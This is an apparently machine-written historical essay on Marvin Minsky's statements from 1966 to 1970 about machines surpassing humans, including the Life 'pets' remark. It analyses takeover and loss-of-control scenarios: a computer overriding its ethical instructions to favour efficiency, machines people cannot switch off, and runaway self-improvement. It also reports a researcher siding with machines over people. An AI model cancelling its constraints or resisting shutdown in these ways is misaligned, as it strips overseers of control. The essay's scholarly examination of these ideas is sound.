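# Marvin Minsky's Public Statements on Machines Superseding Humans, 1970 to 1994

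## Marvin Minsky and the question of machines superseding humans

Marvin Minsky (1927–2016) was an American mathematician and computer scientist, and one of the founders of artificial intelligence. For almost thirty years he also told the public, in essays, in a book and through journalists, that machines would exceed human beings. His best-known line comes from a 1970 article in *Life* magazine, whose writer reported him as saying that computers might keep us as pets. In 1994, in *Scientific American*, he called future robots "our children". The pets remark sounds like a threat, while the later phrase suggests that robots would be our heirs. The two quotations alone don't show whether he changed his mind in between, or whether he meant the pets remark at all.

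### Career

Minsky grew up in New York, served in the US Navy at the end of the Second World War, and took a bachelor's degree at Harvard in 1950 and a doctorate in mathematics at Princeton in 1954. In 1951, as a graduate student, he built a device of tubes and motors called SNARC, which his obituary in Communications of the ACM (2016) describes as the first randomly wired neural network learning machine. An artificial neural network is a set of connected units that imitate nerve cells. According to Winston, in *Marvin Minsky*, a profile for the Association for Computing Machinery, the mathematician John von Neumann sat on his thesis committee, and von Neumann, Norbert Wiener and Claude Shannon, all leading figures in the mathematics of computing and communication, backed him for a junior fellowship at Harvard.

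In September 1955 Minsky joined Shannon, John McCarthy of Dartmouth and Nathaniel Rochester of IBM in asking the Rockefeller Foundation to fund a summer of work on thinking machines. The National Research Council's *Funding a Revolution* (1999), a history of public support for computing, quotes their working conjecture that researchers could in principle describe learning, and every other part of intelligence, exactly enough for a machine to imitate it. The foundation gave $7,500 for the Dartmouth workshop of 1956, where most histories of artificial intelligence begin. The conjecture is about machines imitating intelligence, not exceeding it, but anyone who accepts it must reject the most common reason for thinking that machines will always fall short of people, which is that some part of thought cannot be mechanized.

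Minsky joined the faculty of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) in 1958 and stayed for the rest of his career. He and McCarthy founded its artificial intelligence laboratory, though historians disagree on the date. According to the National Research Council, the two men set up a project in September 1957 under a spoken agreement that got them a room, two programmers, a secretary and a keypunch machine. MIT News' *Marvin Minsky, “father of artificial intelligence,” dies at 88* (2016) dates the laboratory's founding to 1959. *A Marriage of Convenience* (Chiou, Music and colleagues, 2001), a student history, gives the fullest account and explains most of the disagreement. It describes a research group that formed in 1959, joined a larger MIT computing effort called Project MAC in 1963, and became a separate laboratory in 1970. McCarthy had left for Stanford by then. The IEEE Computer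 Society's *Marvin Lee Minsky* lists Minsky as director of the group from 1968 and of the new laboratory from 1970 to 1972, so the *Life* article appeared in the year he began running an independent laboratory.

The Association for Computing Machinery gave Minsky its Turing Award, the highest honour in computer science, in 1969. The citation praises his role in "creating, shaping, promoting, and advancing" the field. His forecasts reached many newspapers, but he did more than promote the field. In the late 1960s he and his MIT colleague Seymour Papert worked out mathematically what perceptrons, a basic kind of neural network, could and could not do, and their book *Perceptrons* dampened much of the enthusiasm for such networks.

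Minsky advised Stanley Kubrick on *2001: A Space Odyssey* (1968), in which HAL 9000, the computer that runs a spaceship, turns on its crew. Arthur C. Clarke's novel of the same title credits Minsky with a fictional breakthrough in the 1980s that made artificial brains like HAL's possible.

### The Pentagon and the press

The Department of Defense provided most of the money for American research on artificial intelligence, through its Advanced Research Projects Agency (ARPA, later DARPA). ARPA opened an office for computing research in 1962, and the National Research Council credits that office with turning scattered small projects into a large and prominent field. J. C. R. Licklider, the office's first head, argued that artificial intelligence was central to the agency's work because better command-and-control systems would depend on it. Under his generous terms, Project MAC spent about a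 third of its $2.3 million a year, or more than $750,000, on artificial intelligence, with few specific objectives. For the first ten or fifteen years, researchers such as Minsky could regard their work as more or less free of immediate applications.

The loose terms of ARPA's funding weaken the case that Minsky's forecasts were salesmanship aimed at the agency, since he could apparently keep the money without promising a superhuman machine. In *Proposal to ARPA for Research on Artificial Intelligence at MIT, 1970-1971*, Minsky and Papert (1970) described their immediate goals as practical systems that would handle objects under visual control and solve problems in the physical world. The Pentagon's support for his work on intelligent machines did give Minsky standing, and made it hard to dismiss him as a dreamer when he talked about where such machines would lead.

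According to *There Was No ‘First AI Winter’* in Communications of the ACM, four of the first ten winners of the Turing Award were specialists in artificial intelligence. Those four (Minsky, McCarthy, Herbert Simon and Allen Newell) founded the field's three leading laboratories. Journalists who wanted an authoritative view of the future of computers therefore had few other people to ask, and were quite likely to end up talking to Minsky at MIT.

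Such views tended to become exaggerated as they moved from the laboratory to the press. The National Research Council writes that early successes led researchers at MIT and at Simon and Newell's institutions to project "bold visions", which grew into "excessive claims" as word of the research reached the public. This account puts some of the responsibility on the researchers and some on the way their work was publicized.

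### Three forms of machine succession

Machine succession is the idea that intelligent machines will replace humans as the leading form of intelligence on Earth. This is a stronger claim than predicting that machines will one day outperform people at every intellectual task, because such machines might remain tools. The idea does not specify how the change would happen, and there are three quite different answers.

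In one scenario, machines seize control against people's wishes, or at least without their consent. This idea is older than the field of artificial intelligence. Muehlhauser (2012), in *AI Risk & Opportunity*, a timeline of early ideas about the dangers of intelligent machines, quotes the British mathematician Alan Turing as saying in 1951 that once machine thinking had started, it would soon "outstrip our feeble powers", and that at some stage people should expect the machines "to take control". Turing does not mention malice or war in this passage, and machines could seize control without either. They would need to act on aims of their own and have the means to achieve them.

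Loss of control, which is easily confused with seizure of control, is a state in which people can no longer correct, stop or replace the machines they depend on. Any seizure of control causes this, but people can also drift into it without any machine trying to take control. A country that let computers run its power grid until no engineer understood the grid any longer would have lost control in this way.

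Another view is that machines will inherit from humanity, taking over much as grown children take over from their parents. The roboticist Hans Moravec called such machines "mind children", and Minsky adopted the name in 1994. The comparison works only if the machines carry on something people care about, such as their knowledge, projects or values; otherwise, they are displacing people. It also assumes that the older generation leaves in its own time, which calling the machines "children" does not guarantee.

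The remaining possibility is that humans become machines, so that the people and their successors are the same individuals. The usual route is brain replacement, which means copying the functions of a brain, part by part or whole, into artificial components. Minsky plainly enjoyed this prospect. The science journalist John Horgan interviewed him at MIT for a 1993 profile. In a later version of his account, *The Many Minds of Marvin Minsky (R.I.P.)*, Horgan (2016) recalls that Minsky answered half-heartedly when asked what superintelligent machines might care about, but warmed up when they discussed converting human minds into digital form. Minsky said that with a backup copy of himself, he could risk taking LSD or undergoing a religious conversion.

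In the same conversation he ran into a difficulty with the idea. He wanted to know what the cellist Yo-Yo Ma feels while playing a concerto, but concluded that he never could, because he would need all of Ma's memories and would then no longer be Minsky. If enough change to a mind replaces the person, then a human who becomes a much greater machine may not survive the change. The result would be closer to an heir, which makes this a case of inheritance again. Whether the two forms are separate therefore depends on what makes someone the same person over time.

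### Good's intelligence explosion

The classic argument that machines would surpass people, and not just match them, appeared in print a year before Minsky's first major statement on the subject. In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, the British mathematician I. J. Good (1965) defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that can "far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever". Because designing machines is one of those activities, an ultraintelligent machine could design a better machine, and Good expected an "intelligence explosion" that would leave human intelligence far behind. He wrote that the first such machine would be the last invention people need ever make, provided that it is "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control".

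The explosion relies on what is now usually called a self-improving program, one that can rewrite itself or design a better successor, which can then do the same. It also relies on someone building the first ultraintelligent machine, and Good's case for that step is weaker. He was replying to B. V. Bowden, who had said on British television in 1962 that a machine with the intelligence of a man would be pointless, because it is easier to make human brains in the usual way. Good agreed that a machine with only human-level intelligence would be poor value, but he thought it "fairly probable" that anyone who could build one could get ultraintelligence for double the cost. He gave no calculation to support that figure.

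Good did not treat the outcome as settled, either. He opened the paper by declaring that the survival of man depends on the early construction of such a machine, but a few pages later granted that the human race might become redundant. He called the machine's value to the world enormous but added that "the sign is uncertain", meaning that it might be an enormous loss. He found it curious that people seldom raised the matter of control outside science fiction. His mechanism is compatible with all three forms of succession. It explains how machines might get far ahead, but what happens to people depends almost entirely on whether the machine is "docile".

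Muehlhauser dates an earlier version of Good's argument to 1959, and the 1965 paper grew out of talks that Good gave in 1962 and 1963. Kubrick also consulted Good about *2001*, according to History of Information's *Irving John Good Originates the Concept of the Technological Singularity*.

### Authored text and reported speech

Minsky's views on these matters survive in text he published under his own name and in reported speech, meaning words that a journalist or another writer attributes to him. The distinction matters because the two do not always agree, and people quote the pets line, which is reported speech, far more than anything he wrote on the subject.

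A reporter may mishear, tidy a rambling answer into a sharp one, or leave out the question that prompted it. Tone is the hardest thing to convey in print, and it mattered more with Minsky than with most people. Before Horgan visited MIT, a former associate of Minsky's begged him not to exploit Minsky's "penchant for outrageous utterances", and advised him to ask whether Minsky meant what he said and to use nothing Minsky would not say three times. Horgan seems to have heeded the warning. When Minsky called him a racist for preferring human science to machine science, Horgan searched his face for irony and found none. Readers of the profile have to rely on Horgan's judgment of Minsky's expression, and most published quotations don't describe his tone at all.

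Reported speech is still evidence, since people can be franker in an offhand remark to a visitor than in an essay. But it needs corroboration from a recording, notes, a second witness, or a passage where the speaker makes the same point in writing.

When a quotation comes from a known text, a reader can usually catch errors in it. History of Information quotes Good's passage on the last invention but ends it at "need ever make", with a full stop, which drops the condition about docility. Anyone with Good's paper can see the cut. A reader cannot check a quotation this way if its source is unknown. The IEEE Computer Society's biography of Minsky ends with two quotations, including "The brain happens to be a meat machine", and gives no source or date for either. Until someone traces such a line, readers cannot tell whether Minsky wrote it, said it, or said something a little like it.

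### The statements, 1966 to 1994

- 1966: "Artificial Intelligence", an essay by Minsky in *Scientific American* (authored text).
- 1970: an article in *Life* magazine that quotes Minsky (reported speech).
- 1984: Minsky's afterword to *True Names*, a science-fiction novella by Vernor Vinge (authored text).
- 1986: *The Society of Mind*, Minsky's book on how minds work (authored text).
- 1994: "Will Robots Inherit the Earth?", an essay by Minsky in *Scientific American* (authored text).

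## The 1966 essay on artificial intelligence in Scientific American

Minsky published "Artificial Intelligence" in *Scientific American* in September 1966, four years before *Life* quoted him. The magazine devoted the issue to computers, and the contents page of *Volume 215, Issue 3* (1966) lists articles on computer logic and memory, programming, and time-sharing, which lets many people use one machine at once. Minsky described several programs of the day. One solved the geometric analogies found in intelligence tests, another played checkers, a third answered algebra problems posed in English, and a fourth worked out the solid shapes in a photograph. He ended with a few paragraphs about the future, which people still quote.

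Minsky (1961) had already foreseen an era "quite possibly dominated" by machines that solve problems in *Steps Toward Artificial Intelligence*, a technical survey. In the same year he said that "within our lifetime machines may surpass us in general intelligence", a remark that Muehlhauser (2016) found while studying old AI forecasts. Minsky did not explain in either remark how machines would get that far, but he offered a mechanism in the 1966 essay.

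### How a program could improve itself

In 2016 Scientific American reprinted most of the closing argument as *A Veiled Warning on Artificial Intelligence from 1966*. Minsky first argued that before a program could improve itself substantially, it would need at least a rudimentary understanding of how it solves problems, which he also called "a model of its own workings". A program can easily read its own instructions because they are stored in the computer's memory, but that doesn't mean it knows what each instruction contributes to the result.

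The program would also need "some ability to recognize an improvement when it found one". That is easy in checkers, where a better player wins more games, but general intelligence has no such score. In *From Seed AI to Technological Singularity via Recursively Self-Improving Software*, a survey of the idea, Yampolskiy (2015) notes that a change which helps a general-purpose program in one area may hurt it in another, making it hard to tell whether the new version is better. Minsky didn't discuss this difficulty in the closing argument, though he asked only for "some ability".

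With a model of itself and a way to judge changes, the program could apply its ordinary problem-solving ability to improving itself. Minsky saw "no inherent reason" why a machine could not do this. He admitted that the programs of 1966 were "not quite smart enough", because they could improve only programs much simpler than themselves. In a chain of such programs, each would produce one less capable than itself. But he predicted that once people had written programs with a genuine capacity for self-improvement, "a rapid evolutionary process will begin".

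John von Neumann had described a similar turning point in work that appeared as a book only in 1966, after his death. The University of Illinois Press advertised the book in the same issue as Minsky's essay, Scientific American's *Information* (1966). In a passage that Yampolskiy quotes, von Neumann wrote of a "critical size" for machines that build other machines. Below it each generation is poorer than the last, and above it the process can become "explosive". Von Neumann's threshold was one of complexity, whereas Minsky's was one of self-understanding. Minsky's program had only to understand itself well enough to get started, while Good's 1965 argument began with a machine that already surpassed people at everything.

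Starting self-improvement may be the hard part. The same issue carried an article by the computer scientist Christopher Strachey, and the magazine's summary of it describes putting a problem into a computer's language as "primarily intuitive rather than formal". If Strachey was right, a program that rewrites programs needs something like intuition, which Minsky expected to appear only after self-improvement had begun. Yampolskiy reports a stronger form of this objection, that a program would need more than human ability to "get the ball rolling". Minsky did not spell out an answer, but his word "rudimentary" suggests one. A little understanding might let a program make small improvements, including to its own understanding, and build on them.

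Minsky gave no argument for the word "rapid", which is the weakest step in his reasoning. Successive gains can shrink as easily as they grow. Yampolskiy gives the example of a program that speeds up other programs and then works on its own code. The first pass might speed it up by 20 per cent and the next by 3 per cent, and after a few more there would be nothing left to gain. The philosopher David Chalmers has argued that a machine able to build a slightly more capable machine would lead, after enough generations, to superintelligence. His proof, as Yampolskiy summarizes it, assumes that each increase in intelligence brings a proportionate increase in the ability to design the next machine. Minsky's claim needed a similar assumption, which he never stated.

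In 2015 Yampolskiy called recursive self-improvement, in which a program also gets better at improving itself, "a purely theoretical concept", with no working example. In September 2026 Anthropic reported that its model Claude "leads" 26 per cent of its AI research and development under human supervision. OpenAI reported that month that it had a system that does well-defined research tasks lasting a few days, while people still set the priorities. Both companies were measuring their own work. Cunningham and co-authors found in the same month that the feedback loops are not yet strong enough to sustain themselves.

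### The passage missing from the 2016 reprint

The reprint has an ellipsis between "a rapid evolutionary process will begin" and Minsky's last sentence, about control. Other writers quoted most of what the editors cut, and Yampolskiy gives the first two missing sentences in full. Minsky wrote that as the machine "improves both itself and its model of itself", people would begin to see the phenomena associated with the words "consciousness", "intuition" and "intelligence". He added that it was hard to say how close this threshold was, but once it was crossed "the world will not be the same".

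The mechanism depends on improving the model as well as the machine. A program that rewrites itself makes its old self-description wrong. If it doesn't correct the description, it will plan its next change based on code it no longer has.

The passage also shows that Minsky thought self-improvement could lead to intelligence, and perhaps to consciousness. He put both words in quotation marks and wrote of the "phenomena associated with the terms", which suggests that he saw them as loose labels for things a machine could have. He did not explain why a machine with a good model of itself should be conscious.

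Arthur C. Clarke's essay *The Mind of the Machine* (Playboy, 1968) preserves another sentence. As quoted there, Minsky rejected the idea that machines would come close to human intelligence "and then stop", and did not expect people to keep up with them for ever "in wit and wisdom". The wording is probably close to the original, since Clarke's text matches Yampolskiy's and the reprint's almost exactly wherever they overlap. But Clarke dropped the phrase about the machine's model of itself and marked another omission just before the sentence on stopping, so these quotations do not give the whole passage.

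Much of the case for machines exceeding people rests on the sentence about stopping. Nothing in the mechanism limits a program that is rewriting itself to human intelligence, though that level is a natural landmark for humans. A sceptic could reply that the gains might run out below the human level or a little above it, and Minsky gives no reason in that sentence why they wouldn't.

The cut also changes the tone. In the original, Minsky admitted that he did not know how near the threshold was before he raised the question of control. The reprint omits this admission, so the question directly follows the rapid process, under a headline describing the extract as a "veiled warning".

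### "Assuming that we would want to"

In the essay's last sentence, Minsky wrote that the presence of "intellectually superior beings" would utterly change the nature of human activities and aspirations, whether or not people could keep "some sort of control of the machines, assuming that we would want to".

In his aside, Minsky separated wanting to keep control of the machines from being able to keep it. Most discussions of control take the wish for granted and deal only with the ability. People might lose control because the machines are too clever for them, or they might give it up by choice. Minsky did not say that they would or should give it up. But if machines surpassed people in wisdom as well as wit, overruling them could mean replacing a better decision with a worse one, and some people might then prefer to let the machines decide. His change from "machines" to "beings" within the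 sentence may hint at another reason, since controlling a being is harder to defend than controlling a machine, which needs no justification.

The aside could also be a joke. Minsky liked to provoke, as Horgan's informant warned, and six words can't show how far he had thought the matter through. Clarke took them seriously, calling the phrase "ominous" and complaining that few if any studies of the social effects of computers had faced the problem. Good had written that playing with fire once helped people keep the other animals at bay, and Clarke replied that when the ultraintelligent machine arrives, "we may be the 'other animals'". The passage Clarke quoted from Minsky contains no such warning.

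Minsky's phrase "changed utterly" could describe a liberation or a disaster, and his preceding argument gives no grounds for choosing between them. He explained only how a program could get better at solving problems and why it need not stop at the human level. To call the result good or bad, he would have had to say what the machines would want, or who would decide what they did. I. J. Good had at least made his hopes depend on a "docile" machine. Minsky's final sentence also does not go as far as predicting that machines would supersede humans. In it, people still have activities and aspirations alongside the superior beings, and Minsky left open which of them would be in charge.

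### "Within a generation"

A year later Minsky made a forecast with a timeframe in *Computation: Finite and Infinite Machines* (1967), a textbook on the mathematical theory of what computers can and cannot do. Muehlhauser, who tracked down the original sources of many early predictions, quotes the passage from page 2. Minsky described a technological revolution in "the mechanization of intellectual processes", whose beginnings included machines that play games, learn to play them, and handle abstract mathematics and ordinary language. He was convinced that within a generation "few compartments of intellect will remain outside the machine's realm", and added that "the problem of creating 'artificial intelligence' will be substantially solved".

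Writers often shorten Minsky's 1967 forecast. American Heritage's *The Myth of Artificial Intelligence* (2001) joins the opening words "within a generation" directly to the clause about the problem being solved, omitting the clause that shows what Minsky meant by "substantially". He expected a few compartments of intellect to remain beyond machines. The forecast also gives a date only for machines matching human abilities, while the 1966 passage has them surpassing people at no stated date. Combining the two produces a bolder prediction than he made in either place.

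If a generation is 25 to 30 years, the forecast's deadline fell between 1992 and 1997. Minsky later recalled early expectations that fit that range. When an interviewer for PBS's *Artificial Intelligence Pioneer* suggested that the researchers at Dartmouth in 1956 had expected true artificial intelligence in 10 or 15 years, he corrected the figure to "maybe 30 or 40 years, within a human lifetime", or 1986 to 1996. By then he had reason to remember himself as cautious, but his 1961 remark about "our lifetime" supports his account.

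The date was optimistic for its time, though others shared it. By 1970, Good estimated that an ultraintelligent machine would arrive in about 1994, give or take ten years. In a 1972 survey of 67 British and American computer scientists, which Muehlhauser also reports, 27 per cent expected computers with adult human intelligence within 20 years, another 32 per cent expected them within 20 to 50 years, and the remaining 42 per cent or so thought it would take longer.

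The forecast had failed by 1997, even if a generation is counted as 30 years. IBM's Deep Blue beat the chess champion Garry Kasparov that year, but American Heritage reports that most people soon decided it had won simply through a mass of calculation. Minsky had changed his tone well before then, and by 1982 he was calling the AI problem "one of the hardest science has ever undertaken".

The generation Minsky forecast in 1967 is much longer than the three to eight years that Darrach (1970) attributed to him in *Life*. American Heritage blurs the difference by following the 1967 forecast with a garbled version of the pets line, "Within 10 years computers won't even keep us as pets", as though Minsky had said both at once. It names no source for the addition. A reader would conclude that Minsky expected machines to have no use for people by 1977, though his forecast gave them until the 1990s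 to catch up.

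## The 1970 Life magazine article and the line about pets

In its issue of 20 November 1970, *Life*, a weekly picture magazine with millions of American readers, published *Shaky, the first electronic person*, a report by the journalist Brad Darrach on laboratories that were trying to build thinking machines. The article attributes about a dozen statements to Minsky, including the remark about pets near the end. Muehlhauser documents that Minsky denied quotations in the article after seeing it in print, so the article is firm evidence only of what *Life* told its readers he had said.

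Darrach built the article around Shakey (he spelled it "Shaky"), a wheeled robot at the Stanford Research Institute that ran on a computer in a nearby room. In his opening scene, a scientist types an order to push a block off a platform. The robot finds the right room, pushes a ramp against the platform, rolls up it and nudges the block off. Shakey needed the ramp because it had no arm to reach the block from the floor. The institute had set it this task in October 1969, according to *1967*, a page about the robot on the website Cyberneticzoo. Darrach admitted that Shakey understood only about 100 words of written English, but he took the scene as proof that machines can think before introducing Minsky.

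### Three to eight years

Darrach wrote that Minsky had recently told him "with quiet certitude" that in three to eight years there would be a machine with "the general intelligence of an average human being". That meant between 1973 and 1978. The machine would read Shakespeare, grease a car, tell a joke, play office politics and get into a fight. Programs of the time could play good checkers and respectable chess, but none came near the mixed abilities of an ordinary adult that Minsky was describing.

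Once it matched an average person, the machine would educate itself "with fantastic speed". It would be a genius within a few months, and a few months after that its powers would be "incalculable".

Four years earlier Minsky had described a program that understands its own workings and rewrites itself. The machine in the *Life* quotation only educates itself, which is a weaker mechanism. A person of average ability who studies very fast becomes well-read but still has average ability. To become a genius, the machine would also have to change the way it thinks, and the quotation contains no explanation of how it would do that.

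The year before, in *Slaves or Master?* (1969), a Playboy article on robots, Minsky had given a reason to expect rapid progress. He argued that machines evolve "millions of times faster" than living things because "we can combine separate improvements directly", while nature has to wait for lucky recombinations. Since "we" refers to human engineers, the argument explains why engineering is faster than evolution but doesn't show how fast a machine would improve without engineers. It also assumes that separate improvements can be combined.

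Minsky's forecast is hard to reconcile with the research Darrach described in the same article. That autumn Minsky and Papert had begun a two-year "crash attack" on the problem of learning, in which they were trying to teach a computer to understand nursery rhymes. Papert told Darrach that the machine needed a page of instructions to grasp that when Mary had a little lamb, she didn't eat it. The project would take two of the three years in Minsky's shortest estimate for a machine that could read Shakespeare. His longest estimate, eight years, left only somewhat more time.

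Darrach checked the forecast with other researchers. Many thought the timetable a little wishful, and a common reply was "give us 15 years," or about 1985, which was seven to twelve years later than Minsky had predicted. According to Darrach, they all agreed that the machine would come and that it might end war and poverty.

Minsky was not the only researcher to predict early dates. Muehlhauser found that I. J. Good had guessed in 1962 that machines would set off an explosive development in science by 1978, though he later pushed the date back. Claude Shannon, who had backed Minsky's fellowship at Harvard, wrote in 1963 that machines getting smarter than people and starting to take over, if it ever happened, was "a long way in the future". Most of the computer scientists in the 1972 survey also expected a longer wait than Darrach's experts did. Darrach's experts were probably unanimous because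 of whom he chose to ask.

Right after describing the colleagues' hopes, Darrach reported that some computer scientists feared the machine might become a Golem, the clay servant of Jewish legend that escapes its maker's control. He gave the example of Minsky, who said that "man's limited mind" might not be able to control "such immense mentalities". In this remark, people would lose control because the machines are too intelligent for them, but the reasons Minsky gave later in the article would also apply to much less intelligent machines.

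### Work and leisure

Allen Newell and Herbert Simon had devised a method by which a program first looks for the right category of answer and then accepts one that is good enough. Minsky then joked that they had modelled it on "the way Herb Simon's mind works".

He then made his most hopeful statement in the article, "The machine dehumanized man, but it could rehumanize him." Darrach explained, outside quotation marks, that computers could take over routine work and even tedious thinking, leaving billions of people free to spend most of their time as they liked. Minsky seems to have meant that factory machines had made people work like machines, and that thinking machines could release them. He didn't mention in this remark who would own the machines or how people without jobs would get an income.

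Simon saw a danger in the same prospect. He told Darrach that the Puritan work ethic might crumble too fast, and that masses of people might "succumb to the diseases of leisure". This could happen even if every computer did exactly as its owners wished. Simon had once expected people to keep more of the work. In a 1960 essay that Muehlhauser quotes, he predicted that machines would be technically able to do any human job within twenty years, but that people would keep an economic advantage in some manual work and in face-to-face services.

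### The argument about control

Minsky's hope and Simon's worry both assume that the machines stay obedient. Darrach had already reported a reason to doubt this. At Stanford, the geneticist Joshua Lederberg and the computer scientist Edward Feigenbaum were using a computer on problems in chemistry, and reprogramming it for each one took a long time. Lederberg wondered whether they could teach the computer how they wrote programs and let it program itself. After some success in chemistry, he was convinced that computers would be able to do this in any field.

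Darrach called a computer that writes its own programs autonomous and asked whether it would be as independent as a human being. Peter Ossorio, a philosopher at the University of Colorado, told him that any system that does one thing after another has to choose among its options, and he counted this as free will. By that standard almost every computer of 1970 had free will, so the argument does not show that self-programming computers are especially dangerous. Self-programming matters for control because it may let a computer change the instructions people gave it.

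Darrach's second worry was dependence. He wrote that the telephone and power grids, the airlines, the mail and food distribution would all break down if somebody disconnected their computers. He expected economic planners and the Department of Defense to hand over more decisions to computers for the sake of efficiency and speed. From there he built an argument that ends with the line about pets. Only some of its steps are in Minsky's own words, as *Life* printed them.

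| Part | Claim | Whose words |
|---|---|---|
| Premise | Countries depend on computers and will give them decisions on which human survival may turn. | Darrach's narration, partly credited to unnamed experts |
| Premise | Nothing guarantees that the machines will consider human interests unless people provide the guarantee, which will be hard. | Darrach's paraphrase of Minsky |
| Premise | An autonomous computer could write a program that cancels its ethical instructions. | Darrach's narration, with no speaker named |
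| Premise | Computers will design better computers, and so on without limit, until people may be unable to keep track of them. | Darrach's paraphrase of "the men at Project MAC" and his own narration, with Minsky quoted: "I'm afraid the spiral could get out of control" |
| Premise | People could not afford to switch such a system off. | Minsky, quoted |
| Condition | A computer in charge of the economy or the nuclear defences puts its own efficiency above its ethical obligation. | Darrach's narration |
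| Conclusion | People might never get control back, and would live only as long as the computers let them. | Minsky, quoted |

Darrach chose the order of the quotations and left out nearly all the questions Minsky was answering. He may have summarized Minsky faithfully in the unquoted steps of the argument, several of which come straight after a paraphrase of him, but readers can't tell.

In Darrach's paraphrase, Minsky thought a guarantee was hard to provide because people have never been able to guarantee that their own decisions serve their own interests. On this view the machines would share a failing with governments, which make decisions that hurt their citizens in ways nobody can rule out in advance. But citizens can often replace a government, and most of the argument is about why they couldn't replace the machine.

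The step about cancelling ethical instructions is the weakest. Darrach imagined a supercomputer with a program that tests important decisions for their value to human beings, and objected that the computer could write another program to override the test. But the ability to override the test is no reason to expect that it would. Darrach called the test an external restraint, which assumes that the computer's real aim is something else, such as running an economy efficiently, and that concern for people gets in the way. If concern for people were the aim, the computer would have no reason to remove it. Neither man explained how to build a machine with that aim, and the danger Darrach described comes from leaving that problem unsolved.

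The spiral makes a mistake of this kind harder to catch. Darrach wrote that the larger computers of 1970 were already difficult to monitor. If each machine designs a much more complex successor, people would soon have to monitor one that no human designed. Darrach quotes only one expression of fear from Minsky, "I'm afraid," and it concerns this runaway process.

Darrach then asked why people wouldn't just unplug the computer. Minsky gave two reasons. First, he said that switching off a system that defends a country or runs its economy is "like cutting off its food supply". Second, he put the Russians "only about three years behind us" in artificial intelligence, and said that with the American system off "they would have us at their mercy". In both cases, people could still switch the computer off, but the consequences would be more than they could bear.

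This part of the argument doesn't require the machine to be very intelligent. A mediocre computer that ran the power grid would be just as hard to switch off if nobody had kept another way to run the grid. A country could avoid this by keeping trained staff and an older system in reserve. Competition discourages that, because the reserve slows a country down while its rival goes ahead without one.

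Minsky and Papert believed, in Darrach's paraphrase, that people must solve the problem of control before putting computers in charge of systems essential to society's survival. This makes their argument a warning rather than a prophecy. But Minsky's point about the Russians counts against this remedy, because a government that fears its rival will be tempted not to wait if waiting would use up a three-year lead. Darrach did not report how Minsky thought the United States could both wait and stay ahead.

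### What the pets line says

Darrach wrote that if a computer in charge of the economy or the nuclear defences ever put its efficiency first, it could destroy the social order or mankind. He then quoted Minsky as saying, "Once the computers got control, we might never get it back." Minsky added that people would survive "at their sufferance" and said, "If we're lucky, they might decide to keep us as pets."

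The line describes what could follow if a computer put efficiency above its obligation to people and people lost control of it. Even then, Minsky said only that computers "might" keep people as pets, and only with luck. That was the good outcome of such a disaster, as Darrach had just named the destruction of mankind as the bad one. The condition about efficiency is in Darrach's sentence, but the condition about control is in Minsky's, so the line is conditional even for a reader who trusts only the quoted words.

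*Life* itself made the line easy to misread. The magazine printed it as a heading on the last page of the article, without the sentences that lead up to it, so readers turning the page saw the line about pets before the reasoning behind it. Later writers who quoted the line alone left out the same context. The preceding heading, about there being no question of "computer malice", is also in quotation marks, although in the text the sentence is Darrach's own.

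The computers in this account never revolt. People lose control by drift, because they can no longer manage without the machines.

People keep pets because they enjoy them, and pets are seldom efficient. A computer that had come to power by putting efficiency above its duty to people would have little reason to keep them as pets. Perhaps that is why Minsky said "if we're lucky". He did not suggest how people could improve their chances, except by solving the problem of control first.

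### "And why not?"

According to Darrach, the people at Project MAC expected a machine more intelligent than man to severely damage man's sense of his own worth, even without a catastrophe. Darrach asked Minsky whether the human brain was out of date, and whether evolution in circuitry had replaced evolution in living tissue. "And why not?" Minsky replied. The brain, he said, "is just a computer that happens to be made out of meat". Darrach saw that Minsky was smiling.

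Minsky may have been answering either question, or both. If the brain is a kind of computer, a better computer could in principle do everything it does, so the brain could go out of date, but it doesn't follow that anyone should be glad about it. Someone can accept that people are computers made of meat and still want them to survive, just as someone can accept that a cathedral is a heap of stone and still object to its demolition. To welcome the replacement, Minsky would have needed a further belief about what is worth preserving, and the answer Darrach printed doesn't include one.

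Minsky's remarks in Playboy the year before suggest why the blow to human pride would not have troubled him much. He had urged readers not to let authorities bully them with claims about what machines will never do, because such claims rest on "pride, not fact". On that view, a better machine would take away only unfounded pride.

Darrach gave two clues to Minsky's tone, the smile over the meat remark and the "quiet certitude" of the forecast. He did not describe how Minsky looked or sounded when he mentioned pets, so readers who take that line as a joke are relying on something other than the article. Minsky may have smiled over the meat remark because he was joking, enjoying the idea, or enjoying its effect on his visitor. The undated "meat machine" line in the IEEE Computer Society's biography may be a shortened version of this remark, which has a date, a witness and the questions that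 prompted it.

Darrach printed Minsky's fear of the spiral and his cheerful "why not?" on neighbouring pages without asking him to reconcile them, but the two are compatible. Minsky feared computers that people put in charge too early and with the wrong priorities, while he welcomed intelligence in a new material. A person can look forward to minds better than human ones and still dread handing the nuclear defences to a badly built one. In the 1966 essay Minsky had left open whether people would even want to keep control, but in *Life* he treated losing it as a disaster.

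### The Pentagon and Ross Quillian

Darrach did not know what to make of the smile. He thought Minsky had lived too long among ideas and circuits, but he also called men like him admirable, even heroic, and thought them haunted by what they had done. He was more critical of lesser researchers who never looked up from their circuits. He also asked about the Pentagon officials who were paying for most of the work. Minsky said he had warned them "again and again" that this was "very dangerous country", and that they didn't seem to understand.

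Darrach named no official who had received such a warning, and he gave no date or occasion. The remark counts only somewhat against reading Minsky's forecasts as an appeal for money. Few people selling a product tell the buyer that it is dangerous, but a danger that the Russians are only three years from possessing is also a reason to keep funding the research.

Darrach took his worries to Ross Quillian, an expert on computer memory whom he described as one of the best-balanced men in the field, with a house full of dogs and children. Quillian was close to Minsky's circle. Davies (1998) summarizes a chapter by Quillian in a 1968 book that Minsky edited. The chapter proposes a model of how people store word meanings, which a program could use to compare and contrast two English words. The Pentagon supported Quillian too, through ARPA, which Quillian (1969) acknowledged as the sponsor of *The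 Teachable Language Comprehender*, a report on a program for understanding language.

Quillian told Darrach he hoped that people and "these ultimate machines" could work together without conflict. If they couldn't, he said, people might have to choose sides, and he knew which side he would take. Darrach ended the article with Quillian's statement that his loyalties went to "intelligent life, no matter in what medium it may arise".

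Taken strictly, Quillian's principle doesn't pick a side, because human beings are intelligent life too. It only rules out favouring people because they are people. But he had just said that he knew his choice, and Darrach, who had hoped for reassurance, clearly took him to mean the machines. If Quillian meant that the more intelligent side deserves more loyalty, he needed another premise, which Darrach did not report.

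Minsky does not say in the article whose side he would take. When he talks about conflict, he speaks as one of the humans, as in "we might never get it back" and "keep us as pets". If Minsky shared Quillian's loyalty to intelligence in any medium, his "And why not?" would be an endorsement of machine succession, but Darrach did not report that he shared it.

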